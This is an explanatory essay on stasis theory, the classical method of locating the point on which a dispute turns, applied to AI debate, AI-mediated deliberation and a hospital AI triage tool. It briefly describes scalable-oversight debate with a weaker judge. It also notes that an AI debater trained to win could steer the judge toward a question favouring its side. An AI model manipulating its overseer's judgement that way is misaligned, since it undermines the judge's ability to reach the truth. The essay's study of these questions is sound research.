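# Locating the real point of disagreement as a tool for AI debate and deliberation

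## What does it mean to locate the real point of disagreement?

People who disagree about what to do may differ over a fact, over what a word covers, over what matters more, or over who has the right to decide. Locating the real point of disagreement means establishing which of these divides them, ideally before they spend time arguing. Greek and Roman teachers of rhetoric sorted legal cases this way, and used the term stasis for the point where two sides' claims meet and on which the decision depends. The idea has become practical again because researchers now have AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge, and use AI to help groups of people reach agreement. Either might work better if someone first identified what the dispute is about, though it might also make no difference.

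Suppose a hospital has a crowded emergency department where nurses do the triage, ranking arriving patients by urgency, and every patient eventually sees a doctor. The management wants an AI tool to take over part of this work and to send some patients home before a doctor has seen them. A senior nurse, the hospital's lawyer, a patients' representative and an official from the regulator all object. They seem to agree, but each has a different objection.

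### Four objections to one tool

The nurse thinks that the tool will miss more emergencies than nurses do. That is a question of fact, a category that includes disputes over what happened, what is true now, what causes what, and what will happen. Research can inform it, but the existing findings are mixed. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health tool on 60 written cases, each in 16 variants. In 33 of its 64 answers to clear emergencies, the tool told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department immediately. The outlook is better for tools that assist hospital staff. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour and El-Banna, 2026) projected 12 to 38 fewer missed critical cases per 10,000 emergency visits,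 along with 45 to 120 more false alarms. Those figures come from a model and depend on its assumptions about how common critical illness is and where the alarm threshold is set. Neither paper tested a hospital tool that sends people home.

The lawyer says that the tool makes diagnoses, and that diagnosis is for doctors. The management replies that it only sorts. The two may agree on every detail of what the software does and still disagree about definition, which covers both what a word means and whether a case falls under it. Some disputes of this kind are only verbal, and disappear once the parties stop using one word in two senses. This one probably would not, because the law attaches consequences to the words. In 2016 the US Congress excluded certain decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the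 regulator's current guidance on which software is excluded. According to a summary by the CITI Program, a provider of training courses, software counts as a device if it makes recommendations directly to patients or produces a definitive diagnosis. A tool that tells the patient to go home may therefore have a different legal status from one that suggests to the nurse that the patient go home.

The patients' representative might accept all the figures and still object that shorter waits aren't worth some missed cases. This is a dispute about value, meaning what is good, right, serious or worthwhile. Ashour and El-Banna's projection illustrates such a trade. If the low ends of their two ranges go together, and the high ends do too, hospital staff would handle three or four extra false alarms for each additional critical case they caught. Modelling can't settle whether that trade is worth making.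 The management's tool would make the opposite trade, with fewer people in the waiting room but some risk to those it sends away. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* points out that rating patients as too urgent worsens crowding, which is associated with worse outcomes. So part of the representative's objection depends on a factual question, how many people are harmed by waiting. The rest depends on whether harm to a patient in the queue matters as much as harm to a patient the hospital turned away.

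The regulator's official has no settled view on any of this, but objects that the hospital is not entitled to decide it alone. That is a question of jurisdiction, meaning who may decide or by what procedure. A patient could raise the same question by insisting on choosing for herself whether to wait. In the European Union, the legislature has partly answered it. The text in *AI Act Documents* lists "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" among the act's high-risk uses, which carry strict obligations. It is less clear which triage systems belong on that list, and RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* describes 148 pages of draft guidance on it. Jurisdiction here depends on a question of definition, much as it depends on the definition of "device" in the United States.

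The nurse's question looked like the simplest of the four, but it also depends on a definition. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the 60 cases, without the 16 variations, to six other AI models and changed only the form of question and answer. With the original wording, which forced the models to pick one of four letters, 17% of their answers to emergency cases were not urgent enough. That figure rose to 50% when the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's own words and let the models answer in prose, and fell to 21% when the models had to answer the same rewritten messages with a letter. All the prose "misses" advised the patient to get seen the same day, often with instructions to go to the emergency department if some sign appeared, but the scorers had to file this advice under "within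 24 to 48 hours". A physician then reviewed 15 contested answers and agreed with at least one of the two AI scorers about what each answer recommended, but the physician's own view of the right urgency was within the test's accepted range in only six. People arguing over whether such tools miss half of all emergencies are therefore arguing partly over what counts as a miss. Differing definitions also affect comparisons between studies. The review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* reports rates of under-triage (rating a patient as less urgent than they are) from 2% to 17.2%, and attributes the low figure in part to a stricter definition that counted only harmful errors.

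### What happens when the two sides answer different questions

Suppose the management answers the patients' representative with a new trial in which the tool missed fewer emergencies than the nurses did. The trial does not address the representative's view that a sick person should not be turned away without a human having looked at them. When this good evidence fails to persuade the representative, the management concludes that the representative is unreasonable. The representative concludes that the management cares only about numbers, and a bigger trial would strengthen both conclusions.

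Something like this seems to happen in public debate. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast about the risks of AI, and compared guests who took opposite sides. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the chatbot company Replika, argued that conversational AI measurably reduces loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not contest the measurements, but argued that human company is what people value, so comfort from an artificial partner may not be the good that Kuyda set out to measure. The two spoke in separate episodes and might have understood each other quickly in conversation. But such pairs were not unusual in the debate over AI and human relationships, where only 265 of 1,030 pairings of an optimistic with a pessimistic argument (about 26%) had incompatible conclusions. In the debate over whether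 AI threatens human existence, 82% did.

The same data suggest that people talk past each other because listeners hear mostly facts and naturally reply with facts. Speakers stated about 91% of their factual premises but left 42.5% of their value premises and nearly 40% of their definitions unstated, so the researchers' models had to infer them.

A debate can also stall on one question and never reach the others. In *Stasis* (2022), the rhetoric scholar Charney recounts George Pullman's analysis of the US Senate hearings on Clarence Thomas's appointment to the Supreme Court. The senators got stuck on whether the alleged sexual harassment had happened. Both sides were arguing about the same question, but the hearing could not settle it because the witnesses were equally credible and there was no further evidence. Other questions about Thomas's fitness for the post went largely unexamined.

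### Cruxes, judges and mediators

A claim is a crux for someone if changing their mind about it would, or might, change their conclusion. "The tool misses no more emergencies than the nurses do" is a crux for the management if bad results would lead it to drop the plan. It is also a crux for the nurse, and since the two disagree about it, it is a double crux, meaning a disputed claim that is a crux for both parties. They should therefore run the trial. The claim is not a crux for the patients' representative, so a trial would not help resolve that dispute. Some AI researchers use the word more loosely. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines a crux as any disputed premise, step of inference or sub-question that emerges from the mismatch between two arguments, whether or not it would change either side's conclusion.

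Scalable oversight refers to methods that let a weaker overseer supervise a more capable AI system. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that carries out a whole social science research project. The project involves many decisions, each with several plausible options, and even an expert would struggle to check the finished work directly.

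One such method is AI debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge, either a person or another model, reads the exchange and decides. Ideally, each debater points to the weakest step in the other's case, so the judge needs to examine only that step. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for an answer unopposed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about a little-known technology before and after the exchange. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate but did not improve with consultancy. Results were mixed when weaker AI models were the judges.

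Every item in that experiment had a correct answer, as is usual in such experiments. In Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, the law and ethics scholar Sandra Wachter objects that the questions in the early experiments had clearly right or wrong answers, while many real questions do not. A debate over the nurse's objection would resemble what researchers have tested, but a debate over the representative's objection would not, and it is hard to say what a judge's "accuracy" would mean there.

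In AI-mediated deliberation, a group of people discuss a matter, and an AI system summarises, asks questions or drafts statements for them. The participants make the decision themselves, without a judge, and the question need not have a correct answer. At the hospital, the system might draft a statement that all four objectors and the management could sign. One danger is that it drafts something like "patient safety comes first", which they would all sign without coming any closer to agreeing about the tool.

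### Three claims that need different evidence

The case for locating the disagreement first runs together three claims:

1. **The sorting claim.** People or AI systems can sort disputes by type.
2. **The remedy claim.** Different types of dispute need different remedies.
3. **The outcome claim.** Sorting a dispute before arguing it leads to a better result.

A person could accept the sorting claim and reject the other two. For example, disputes might fall neatly into types while the same patient conversation helps with all of them. The outcome claim could also fail while the others hold, if people find the right remedy without help or if sorting takes more time than it saves.

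To support the sorting claim, a researcher would have several sorters label the same disputes independently and check that they agree more often than chance. Because sorters can share a mistake, the disputants should also agree that the label fits, and it should predict something, such as which new information would shift their views. Labels are easier to produce than to check. *TruthSplit* (2026) describes a system in which language models classify disagreements as value conflicts, differences of definition, gaps in assumptions or differences of priority, but labels of that kind still need checking with the disputants.

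A test of the remedy claim would try each remedy on each type of disagreement. It would give the same new evidence to people divided over a fact and to people divided over a value, and would offer both kinds of group help with defining their terms or striking a bargain. If the claim is right, evidence should help much more with the factual disputes, and the other remedies should show their own patterns. Koçak and colleagues match disputes over forecasts with accumulating evidence, causal disputes with research and critical tests, and disputes over definitions and values with translation, reframing or negotiation. They take these matches from earlier work on conflict and did not test them. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) offers some relevant evidence, having measured whether discussion among AI models made participants' preferences follow more consistently from the considerations they accepted.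 The average gain was about 30% of the gain in human groups. Results were better on practical questions, and the effect was negative on ethically contested topics such as begging policy in the Swedish city of Uppsala. This suggests that one procedure did not suit every topic, but the topics differed in other ways too, and the remedy claim also requires evidence that a different remedy succeeds on value questions.

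### The experiment that would test the outcome claim

The ideal experiment would have the same participants work through the same disputes with and without the sorting step. No published experiment on AI debate appears to have made this comparison.

The effect of identifying the type of disagreement first is easy to test with AI debaters and an AI judge. A researcher can run a dispute, restart the models, and run it again with an added instruction to establish first whether the parties differ over fact, definition, value or jurisdiction. Human participants would remember the first debate, so each would instead take part in several disputes, with this sorting step included in a randomly chosen half.

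Everything else has to stay fixed. In an earlier study, Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that AI models scored 6.4 points higher on triage when the cases read like messages from patients than when they came in exam format, but that study had changed the instructions, the answer format and some of the content together. When they used the original cases and held the facts constant, the models scored 3.1 points lower on the patient-style version. A comparison group matters just as much. One of the three large citizen deliberation events covered in *Beyond Polarization* (2026) had no comparison group, so the researchers could not separate the effect of deliberating from the effect of answering the same survey twice.

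A sorting step also makes participants spend more time and attention on the dispute, and either might help by itself. So the experiment needs a condition in which participants spend as long on something else, such as summarising the dispute. Another condition could deliberately give them the wrong label. If groups told that a question of fact is a question of value do as well as correctly labelled groups, then the benefit comes from pausing to think rather than from the sorting.

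The mix of disputes should include easy ones. In *From Debate to Deliberation* (2026), AI agents that followed a structured procedure scored 0.95 points higher than agents in an unstructured debate on 40 non-routine tasks, but did much worse on the five routine tasks, at 5.39 against 8.58. The procedure had many parts, so the result can't be attributed to sorting disputes by type, but it does suggest that structure hurts performance when there is little to resolve.

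The hardest choice is what to count as a better result. For the nurse's question, the researcher can use cases with known outcomes and measure accuracy, but the representative's question has no correct answer to check against. *Automatic generation of DRI Statements* (2025) notes that most measures of deliberation look at the process, such as whether people justified their views and treated each other with respect, and that measuring the result raises the question of what a good result is. One possible measure is whether each side can state the other's objection in terms the other accepts. Another is meta-consensus, which is agreement about which beliefs, values or options are reasonable or at issue, without agreement on the decision. A third is whether the losers accept the procedure, which would suit the official's objection best. Researchers would have to fix the measure for each type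 of dispute in advance, but choosing it by type would mean relying on the sorting claim to test the outcome claim.

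## How does stasis theory sort a dispute?

Hermagoras of Temnos, a Greek teacher of rhetoric in the second century BC, drew up the first formal method for finding the point a case depends on. His book is lost, but scholars have rebuilt the method from about sixty quotations in later authors. *Classical Systems of Stases in Greek* (Nadeau, 1959) traces how his successors changed it. Cicero described the method in *De Inventione*, a handbook from his youth, translated in *The Orations of Marcus Tullius Cicero, Volume 4* (1903). In the first century AD, Quintilian compared the rival systems then in use in *Institutio Oratoria*. A century later, Hermogenes arranged the types of issue in *On Stasis* (also known as *On Issues*) as questions for an advocate to ask in order.

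These men trained advocates, so most of their examples are trials, often invented for school exercises. Hermagoras's four main types were conjecture, definition, quality and transfer of jurisdiction. They closely match, in the same order, the objections that the nurse, the lawyer, the patients' representative and the regulator's official made to the hospital's triage tool.

### From the charge to the point for decision

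Cicero explains the procedure with Orestes, who in Greek legend killed his mother Clytemnestra because she had murdered his father, Agamemnon. It runs as follows:

1. The prosecutor makes a charge: you killed your mother unlawfully.
2. Orestes replies that he killed her lawfully.
3. The two statements produce a question: did he act lawfully?
4. Orestes gives his reason, that she had murdered his father. The prosecutor attacks it: she could have been brought to justice without her son committing a crime.
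5. That leaves the point the judge must decide: was it right for Orestes to kill his mother because she had killed his father?

Both sides accept that Orestes killed Clytemnestra and that she killed Agamemnon, so nobody has to prove either. Cicero adds that if Orestes had no reason to give for the killing, he would have no defence and there would be nothing left to argue about. When a defendant denies the act, the question and the point for decision are both whether he did it.

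Nadeau illustrates the steps with a different killing. The accused says he was within his rights because the dead man had been lying in ambush, and the prosecutor answers that there was no ambush. Like Orestes, the accused first replies that he acted lawfully, but his judge needs evidence about what the dead man was doing, while Orestes's judge has to decide whether a reason is good enough. Sorting by the first reply would treat the two cases alike. So if different types of dispute do need different remedies, whoever sorts them has to follow the exchange to the point for decision before choosing a remedy.

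That point may depend on what the accuser says next. Quintilian imagines a defendant who admits a killing but says that the victim was an adulterer, whom the law allowed him to kill. If the accuser has no answer, the dispute is over. If the accuser says that the victim was no adulterer, that denial determines the question to be decided.

The same question can also come up with the roles reversed. In another of Quintilian's cases, the law bars professional actors from the first fourteen rows of the theatre, and a man who has performed only in a magistrate's private gardens sits there. Officials might prosecute him under the seating law, or they might throw him out and he might sue them for assault. In either trial, the court has to decide what counts as working as an actor.

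Some disputes contain no point that a judge could decide. Hermagoras listed four kinds: those with too little evidence, those with all the evidence on one side, those with equal evidence on both sides, and those that allow no conclusion, such as whether Alexander the Great should have believed a dream that told him not to trust dreams. The Clarence Thomas hearings look like a case of equal evidence, so on Hermagoras's view the senators might have done better to argue about a different question.

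### One case through all four types

Hermogenes describes a man who is caught burying a recently killed body in a remote place and charged with homicide. Just and Gabrielsen (2023) analyze the same case under all four types in *Persuasive Figures*.

If the man says that he killed nobody, the stasis is conjecture, the ancient name for a question of fact. Anyone can see the burial, but the judge has to infer the killing from it. Conjecture also covers the present and the future. One of Cicero's examples is whether Rome will suffer if it leaves Carthage unharmed. This is a forecast, like the nurse's prediction that the tool will miss more emergencies.

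If he admits the killing but denies that it was murder, the stasis is definition. Cicero and Hermogenes both explain this type with a theft. In Hermogenes's version, a man has stolen private property from a temple. The penalty for temple robbery is death, while a thief only has to pay back double. In Cicero's version, someone steals a sacred vessel from a private place. In both, the parties agree about what happened, and each has to define the two crimes and show which definition fits.

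If a defendant admits murder but says it was justified, the stasis is quality. This corresponds roughly to a question of value, and Cicero includes under it whether an act was just or unjust, useful or useless. But much of it concerns blame. Hermogenes separates defendants who deny doing anything wrong from those who admit a wrong and set something against it, such as a benefit that resulted or the victim's own guilt. An ambassador who never left because the treasurer failed to pay his travel money blames the treasurer. Ten generals who failed to recover the dead after a sea battle blame a storm. The prosecutor and the generals may share all their values and still disagree about who was responsible.

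The man may also object that this court should not be trying him. Cicero's grounds for a transfer of jurisdiction also include the wrong accuser, time, law and penalty. In an example from Hermogenes, a man acquitted of homicide later consults an oracle, and the god replies that he gives no oracles to murderers. The man's accusers charge him again, and he answers that the law forbids a second trial on the same charge. The court returns to whether he killed anyone only if that objection fails.

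### Why the defendant retreats in a fixed order

Quintilian ranks the types as lines of defence. The strongest by far is to deny the charge. The second is to say that the act was not the one charged, and the third is to justify the act, which he calls the most honourable defence. A defendant who can do none of these can only hope to use a point of law to make the prosecution itself look improper.

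The first three steps also follow a logical order. Nobody can settle what a thing is before establishing that it exists, or judge it before knowing what it is. Retreating to a later step therefore tends to concede the earlier one. A man who argues that the killing was not murder has more or less admitted to the killing. Each retreat helps the judge because it removes a question from the case. A defendant facing several accusations can answer each one differently. Quintilian mentions one who denies one act, justifies another and pleads a technicality on a third.

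Jurisdiction falls outside this sequence, even though Quintilian puts it last. A defendant who raises it is disputing whether the court should consider fact, definition or quality at all. He can therefore raise it at the start, without admitting anything, or after every other defence has failed. Quintilian ranks the defences by strength, and advocates did not always present them in that order. Cicero, defending Rabirius Postumus, first argued that the action could not be brought against a Roman knight, and then that his client had never received any money. Quintilian thought the money was the deciding issue, because that was the stronger argument.

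The regulator's official could likewise object before the hospital runs a trial of its tool, or after the trial goes well. Objecting early might save the cost of the trial. The order of the other types also matters less when the decision is about the future. The nurse's question can wait if the patients' representative would oppose the tool whatever its error rate.

### Disputes about the wording of a law

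Hermagoras had a separate list for disputes over laws, wills and other texts. Hermogenes supplies examples of all four kinds:

- Letter against intent: the law puts to death any foreigner who climbs the city wall. During a siege, a foreigner climbs it and fights heroically for the city.
- Conflicting laws: one law bars a disinherited son from any share in his father's property, and another gives an abandoned ship to whoever stays on board. A disinherited son stays on board his father's ship.
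- Ambiguity: a man with two sons, Leon and Pantaleon, names "pantaleon" as his heir. Leon splits the word in two, so that it means "everything to Leon".
- Analogy: the law forbids the son of a female prostitute to speak in the assembly. Someone wants to apply it to the son of a man who prostituted himself.

Cicero adds a fifth kind of dispute, about the meaning of a word in the text. Examples are the lawyer's argument about whether the triage tool is a "device" and the question of which triage systems belong on the European Union's high-risk list.

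Theorists have never agreed on where these disputes belong among the types. Hermagoras kept them separate from the types, while Hermogenes put them under quality. Quintilian thought that beginners should learn them separately, but that each comes down to conjecture, definition or quality. Whether the lawmakers meant to execute a heroic foreigner, for instance, is partly a question of fact. Two people sorting disputes today could understand one equally well and still label it differently because they learned different schemes, so a test of the sorting claim has to specify the scheme first. Philosophers have deeper doubts about whether the types can be separated at all.

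### Later versions, and what became of jurisdiction

Jurisdiction has been the least secure of the four main types. Cicero credits Hermagoras with introducing it and attributes others' criticism largely to envy, but he used only three types in later works. Quintilian says only Hermagoras counted four basic types of this kind, although he also reports rival lists of six types that include jurisdiction and of seven that omit it. According to Just and Gabrielsen, writers who wanted a theory for every kind of speech left jurisdiction out because it seemed too closely tied to the courts.

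Quintilian's further argument for leaving out jurisdiction was that a claim about it turns into one of the other types as soon as the speaker gives a reason. Suppose someone tells a father that he may not disinherit his son, because a man who has lost his civil rights cannot take legal action. The father replies that disinheriting a son is not legal action. They now disagree about what legal action is, which is a question of definition. The hospital's case seems to support him, since the official's objection also depended on legal definitions. But a ruling on jurisdiction still determines whether this court, or this hospital, gets to answer the other questions. The remedy is different too, because the parties have to take the matter to someone else or agree on who should decide. These differences seem reason enough to keep jurisdiction as a type.

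Modern authors have revised the list for public debate. Charney uses existence, definition, cause, value and action. Cause is the new one, which the rhetoric scholars Jeanne Fahnestock and Marie Secor added in the 1980s. Causal questions are factual, but it can help to separate them from questions of existence. Charney discusses a magazine article on street crime in which liberals blame poverty and racism while conservatives blame lenient courts. Neither side denies that the crime exists, so more crime statistics alone would not resolve their disagreement.

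Action covers who should do what, and Charney includes jurisdiction in it. This has the drawback of putting "should the hospital adopt the tool?" and "is that for the hospital to decide?" under one heading. She also points out that a policy argument can go through all five types twice, first for the problem and then for the solution. The hospital's staff might agree on all five for the crowding in the emergency department and then have to go through them again for the tool.

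Kock's *Generalizing Stasis Theory for Everyday Use* (2011) keeps fact, definition and quality, but has no separate category for jurisdiction. He replaces laws with norms, which are any standards people appeal to, such as fairness, cost or legality. Under definition, he turns the old questions about legal texts into ways of disagreeing about how a norm applies. There may be no norm that clearly applies, as with cloning, a norm may be vague, its letter and spirit may differ, or two norms may conflict.

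Kock's main example of a conflict is a 2008 newspaper debate about the cartoons of Muhammad that a Danish newspaper had published in 2005. The editor Tøger Seidenfaden called them a gratuitous offence to a peaceful minority, while the academic Frederik Stjernfelt saw them as part of a global struggle for free speech. Kock thinks both men probably accepted both norms and differed mainly over how to interpret and weigh them. If so, they had a meta-consensus that neither noticed. Kock argues that the debate would have helped onlookers more if each man had granted that the other's norm was relevant and then explained why his own should come first. His reading of the two men is plausible, but he bases it on their arguments and does not report asking either of them.

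Kock also recommends a strategy for each type: evidence for disputed facts, consequences or analogies where no norm clearly applies, interpretation for vague norms, and arguments about relevance and weight for conflicting norms. This is a version of the remedy claim, which he proposes but does not test.

In *Arguing over Texts* (2018), the rhetoric scholar Martin Camper builds a system out of the questions about legal texts and applies it to many kinds of text, including religious and literary ones. His six "interpretive stases" are ambiguity, definition, letter versus spirit, conflicting passages, assimilation (the old argument from analogy) and jurisdiction, which here includes disputes over who has the right to interpret the text.

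Just and Gabrielsen keep four types but replace jurisdiction with framing, a dispute over the context or criteria for judging a matter. One of their examples is a Danish estate agent who explained the housing market by buyers' psychology instead of prices. That may well change the debate, but it does not question anyone's right to decide, so their fourth type leaves out most of what jurisdiction covered.

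| Version | Main types | Place of jurisdiction |
|---|---|---|
| Hermagoras | Conjecture, definition, quality, jurisdiction | Separate type |
| Cicero, *De Inventione* | The same four | Separate type |
| Cicero's later works | Conjecture, definition, quality | Dropped |
| Quintilian | Conjecture, definition, quality | Dropped as a type, but taught to beginners as a line of defence |
| Hermogenes | Conjecture, definition, quality, jurisdiction | Separate type |
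| Charney | Existence, definition, cause, value, action | Part of action |
| Kock | Fact, definition, quality | No separate place |
| Camper | Six types of dispute about a text | Separate type |
| Just and Gabrielsen | Fact, definition, evaluation, framing | Replaced by framing |

### Choosing the question in order to win

When several lines of defence are available, Quintilian advises the advocate to choose the stasis he can argue with the most force. His example is the trial of Milo, a Roman politician, for killing his rival Clodius in 52 BC. Cicero argued that Clodius had set an ambush, so the judges had to decide who had ambushed whom. Brutus, who wrote a speech for Milo as an exercise, also celebrated the death of a bad citizen, so the judges would have had to decide whether killing a bad citizen is a good thing. The question for the judges therefore depended partly on the advocate,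 even though the charge and the killing were the same.

An advocate can also steer a case by conceding points. Charney quotes a lawyer who had faced Abraham Lincoln in court and recalled that Lincoln would give away six points and win on the seventh. He could not have kept the points he gave away. Cicero advises speakers to choose points that both sides really do accept and announce the ones that favour their own case. The prosecutor should say both sides agree that Orestes killed his mother, and Orestes should say both sides agree that she killed Agamemnon.

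The same thing happens in public debate, and listeners can miss it. Just and Gabrielsen found an example in Danish newspapers from October 2006. A chief economist at a mortgage lender acknowledged that sales were slowing, that asking prices were falling in many places and that more houses were for sale. He then moved on to the question of what to call these facts and chose a reassuring name, a "soft landing". The market later crashed. Just and Gabrielsen conclude that establishing the point of dispute is itself an act of persuasion.

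Stasis theory has a partial answer to this. An opponent can reject the proposed question, as the accuser did by denying that the dead man was an adulterer. Quintilian also defines the stasis of a whole case as the most important point, on which the matter depends. This suggests a test: if the judge could answer a question either way and reach the same verdict, the case does not depend on it. The test works in court because someone has to give a verdict on a particular charge. In an open debate, one side may say that the cartoons are about free speech and the other that they are about needless offence, and the theory has no rule for deciding which question comes first. It can still help listeners notice when a speaker has changed the question.

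An AI debater trained to win would have the same motive as Cicero to pick a question that favours its side. It would be safer to let the judge choose the question, or to require both debaters to agree on it.

### Evidence that the method works

Even someone with no motive to cheat must use judgement to sort a dispute. Charney knew of no study that had divided a text into stases by its wording alone, though language models now make it easier to try. She treats her own classifications as interpretations that others may challenge, and prefers to classify whole paragraphs because a single sentence can mislead. For example, a paragraph arguing that climate change is real may describe melting glaciers and lethal floods. Those sentences look like claims about effects and seriousness, but they are there to support a claim about existence.

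Evidence on outcomes is harder to find, and the studies that Charney and Kock cite don't isolate the effect of sorting a dispute. Charney lists a 2017 paper by Slater and Groff on using the stases to tutor high school students in reading and writing persuasive texts. Even if the tutoring improved students' essays, that would not show that sorting helps two people in a dispute reach a better decision.

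She also describes Graham and Herndl's ethnographic study of professionals who treat, study and manage pain. The professionals began with quite different ideas of what pain is and developed a productive shared way of discussing it. But the stases were the researchers' tool for analysing the group, so the group's progress does not show that sorting the disagreement helped.

Kock cites a study he carried out with Jørgensen and Rørbech on televised political debates. Representative audiences voted before and after each debate, and debaters who relied on a single ground did significantly better than those who used several. This supports the advice to concentrate on one point, but it does not show that the successful debaters had found the point that really divided the two sides, or that the audience voted more wisely as a result.

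## Can facts, definitions and values be kept apart?

Sorting disputes by type only works if people can tell the types apart. In the 1940s, the American philosopher Charles Stevenson drew one of the clearest distinctions, between disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*, two people disagree in belief when their beliefs cannot both be true and at least one of them wants to reconcile them. They disagree in attitude when they want or approve of things that cannot both happen and at least one of them won't accept the difference.

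In one of Stevenson's examples, John's mother doesn't want him to play football because it is dangerous. John agrees that it is dangerous but wants to play anyway, so injury statistics would not resolve their disagreement.

Most disputes mix disagreement in belief with disagreement in attitude. When a union wants higher wages and the company opposes them, they disagree in attitude. They may also disagree in belief, about how far the cost of living has risen or whether the company could pay more and still make a profit. According to a textbook summary from Oxford University Press, Stevenson thought that attitudes predominate because they determine which beliefs are relevant, and because the dispute is over only when the attitudes no longer conflict. Settling the beliefs therefore ends the dispute only if the attitudes depend on them. An audit might be enough if the company opposes the raise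 only because it thinks it can't afford one, but not if the owners would simply rather keep the money.

Stevenson concluded that some ethical disputes may have no rational resolution, which is apparently why Yale denied him tenure. He still thought that beliefs and attitudes influence each other. For example, people believe they will win the lottery because they want to win, and employees turn against their chief executive when they learn what she earns.

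### Banning the contested word

Stevenson's two kinds of disagreement leave out disputes about words. William James described one in which a man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. Everyone agrees about where the man and the squirrel are, but they disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "go round" means being north, east, south and then west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it.

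The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly from a disagreement about what a word means. His test for such disputes does not require anyone to define the word:

1. Ban the contested word, along with its undisputed synonyms.
2. Using the remaining vocabulary, look for a sentence that the parties still disagree about and that is part of the original dispute.
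3. If there is one, the dispute was not wholly verbal, and the parties can argue about that sentence instead. If there is none, the dispute was probably only about the word.

A sentence is part of the original dispute if reasonable parties who came to agree on whether it is true would then also agree on the original claim. Such a sentence is much like a double crux. People who disagree about whether O.J. Simpson is a murderer can drop the word "murderer" and still disagree about whether he slashed his ex-wife's neck. But if the dispute is about whether Pluto is a planet, the parties may find nothing left to disagree about once they drop the word "planet". If the dispute over the new sentence might also be verbal, the parties can drop another word and repeat the test.

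The result depends on who is arguing. Two philosophers may argue about whether free will is possible in a world where earlier causes determine everything. If they also disagree about whether people in such a world are morally responsible, their dispute is real. Another pair might open with the same sentences but agree completely about responsibility, and differ only over how much of it the term "free will" requires.

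In the hospital's dispute over "diagnosis", the lawyer and the management can drop the word and still discuss what the software does. If they disagree about whether it estimates the likelihood of particular illnesses, an engineer can check. If they agree about what it does, they can use Chalmers's variant of the test, which gives each meaning its own label. Diagnosis-1 could mean naming the patient's illness, and diagnosis-2 could mean making any judgement about a patient's condition that decides their care. Both sides may accept that the software does the second but not the first.

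They could stop there if nothing else were at stake, but the lawyer may also think that no hospital should send a patient home on a computer's judgement alone. That is a question of value, and they can discuss it without using the disputed word. They also still need to know which meaning a court would use, which a legal opinion could tell them but a bigger trial could not. Chalmers would not count this last question as evidence of a deeper dispute, because it bears on the original dispute only through the word's meaning. He does think such questions can matter a great deal, since whether a killing counts as "murder" may be a verbal question and still change someone's life.

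The test has an exception that matters for questions of value. Two people may agree about every consequence of sending a patient home and still disagree about whether it is right. If they ban "right", they will use "ought", and if they ban that too, they may soon be unable to say what they disagree about. Step 3 would then suggest that the dispute is verbal. Chalmers thinks they have run out of words, and calls such disputes "bedrock". The test cannot distinguish a verbal dispute from a bedrock one, so whoever applies it has to judge.

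### Arguing about what a word should mean

Some disputes about words are worth having. Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, imagine two cooks tasting the same chili. One says it is spicy and the other says it isn't spicy at all. They agree about how it tastes, but cooks tend to stop adding spice once everyone calls a dish spicy, so each has a reason to argue for a different threshold for "spicy". Plunkett and Sundell call this a metalinguistic negotiation, a dispute in which people use a word differently and, by using it, press for their own usage.

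Chalmers would not object, because he accepts that there are real questions about what words ought to mean and thinks the astronomers' debate about Pluto was about one of them. Plunkett and Sundell were arguing against a different view, common in moral philosophy, that people who really disagree must mean the same thing by their words.

Their most serious example is whether waterboarding is torture. The United Nations definition covers severe physical or mental suffering inflicted to punish someone or obtain information. The US Justice Department formerly required pain as severe as that of death, organ failure or permanent damage to a significant body function. Two people could agree about exactly what happened to a prisoner but disagree about whether it was torture, and each could be right by their own definition. Replacing the word with torture-1 and torture-2 would remove the confusion,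 but the two people would still disagree about what interrogators may do.

The argument over "diagnosis" may work the same way. The lawyer may prefer the broad meaning because it keeps a doctor involved, and management may prefer the narrow one because it doesn't. A sorter who treats this as a dispute about definition and looks for the correct meaning would then miss the disagreement over whether a doctor should be involved.

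Saying that the dispute is "really" about values would also be too simple. Plunkett and Sundell distinguish the topic of an argument from the reason for having it. A couple arguing about whether Subarus are good cars are still arguing about Subarus, even if they only have the argument because they need to buy a car. Similarly, the lawyer and the management may be arguing about a word because they disagree about the role of doctors. One way to check is to offer the practical result that one side wants without settling how to use the word. If the management promised that a doctor would review every decision to send someone home, the lawyer might no longer care whether the tool "diagnoses".

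Other philosophers doubt that metalinguistic negotiation explains as much as Plunkett and Sundell suggest. Marques argues in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do* that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. *Spicy, tall, and metalinguistic negotiations* objects that, on this theory, huge numbers of competent speakers fail to notice what they are communicating. Plunkett and Sundell accept that speakers may not notice, and say ordinary people can't be expected to have intuitions about such a subtle distinction.

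If they are right, it is harder to test the sorting claim by asking disputants whether a label fits, because two people in a metalinguistic negotiation may sincerely reject the label "definition" and insist that they are talking about torture itself.

### Words that describe and judge at once

A more basic objection is that some words cannot be divided into a factual part and a value part. The philosopher Hilary Putnam uses the example of "cruel" in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays* (2004). A parent who calls a teacher cruel is criticising him, while a historian who writes that a king was cruel may only be describing him. Philosophers call such words thick ethical concepts.

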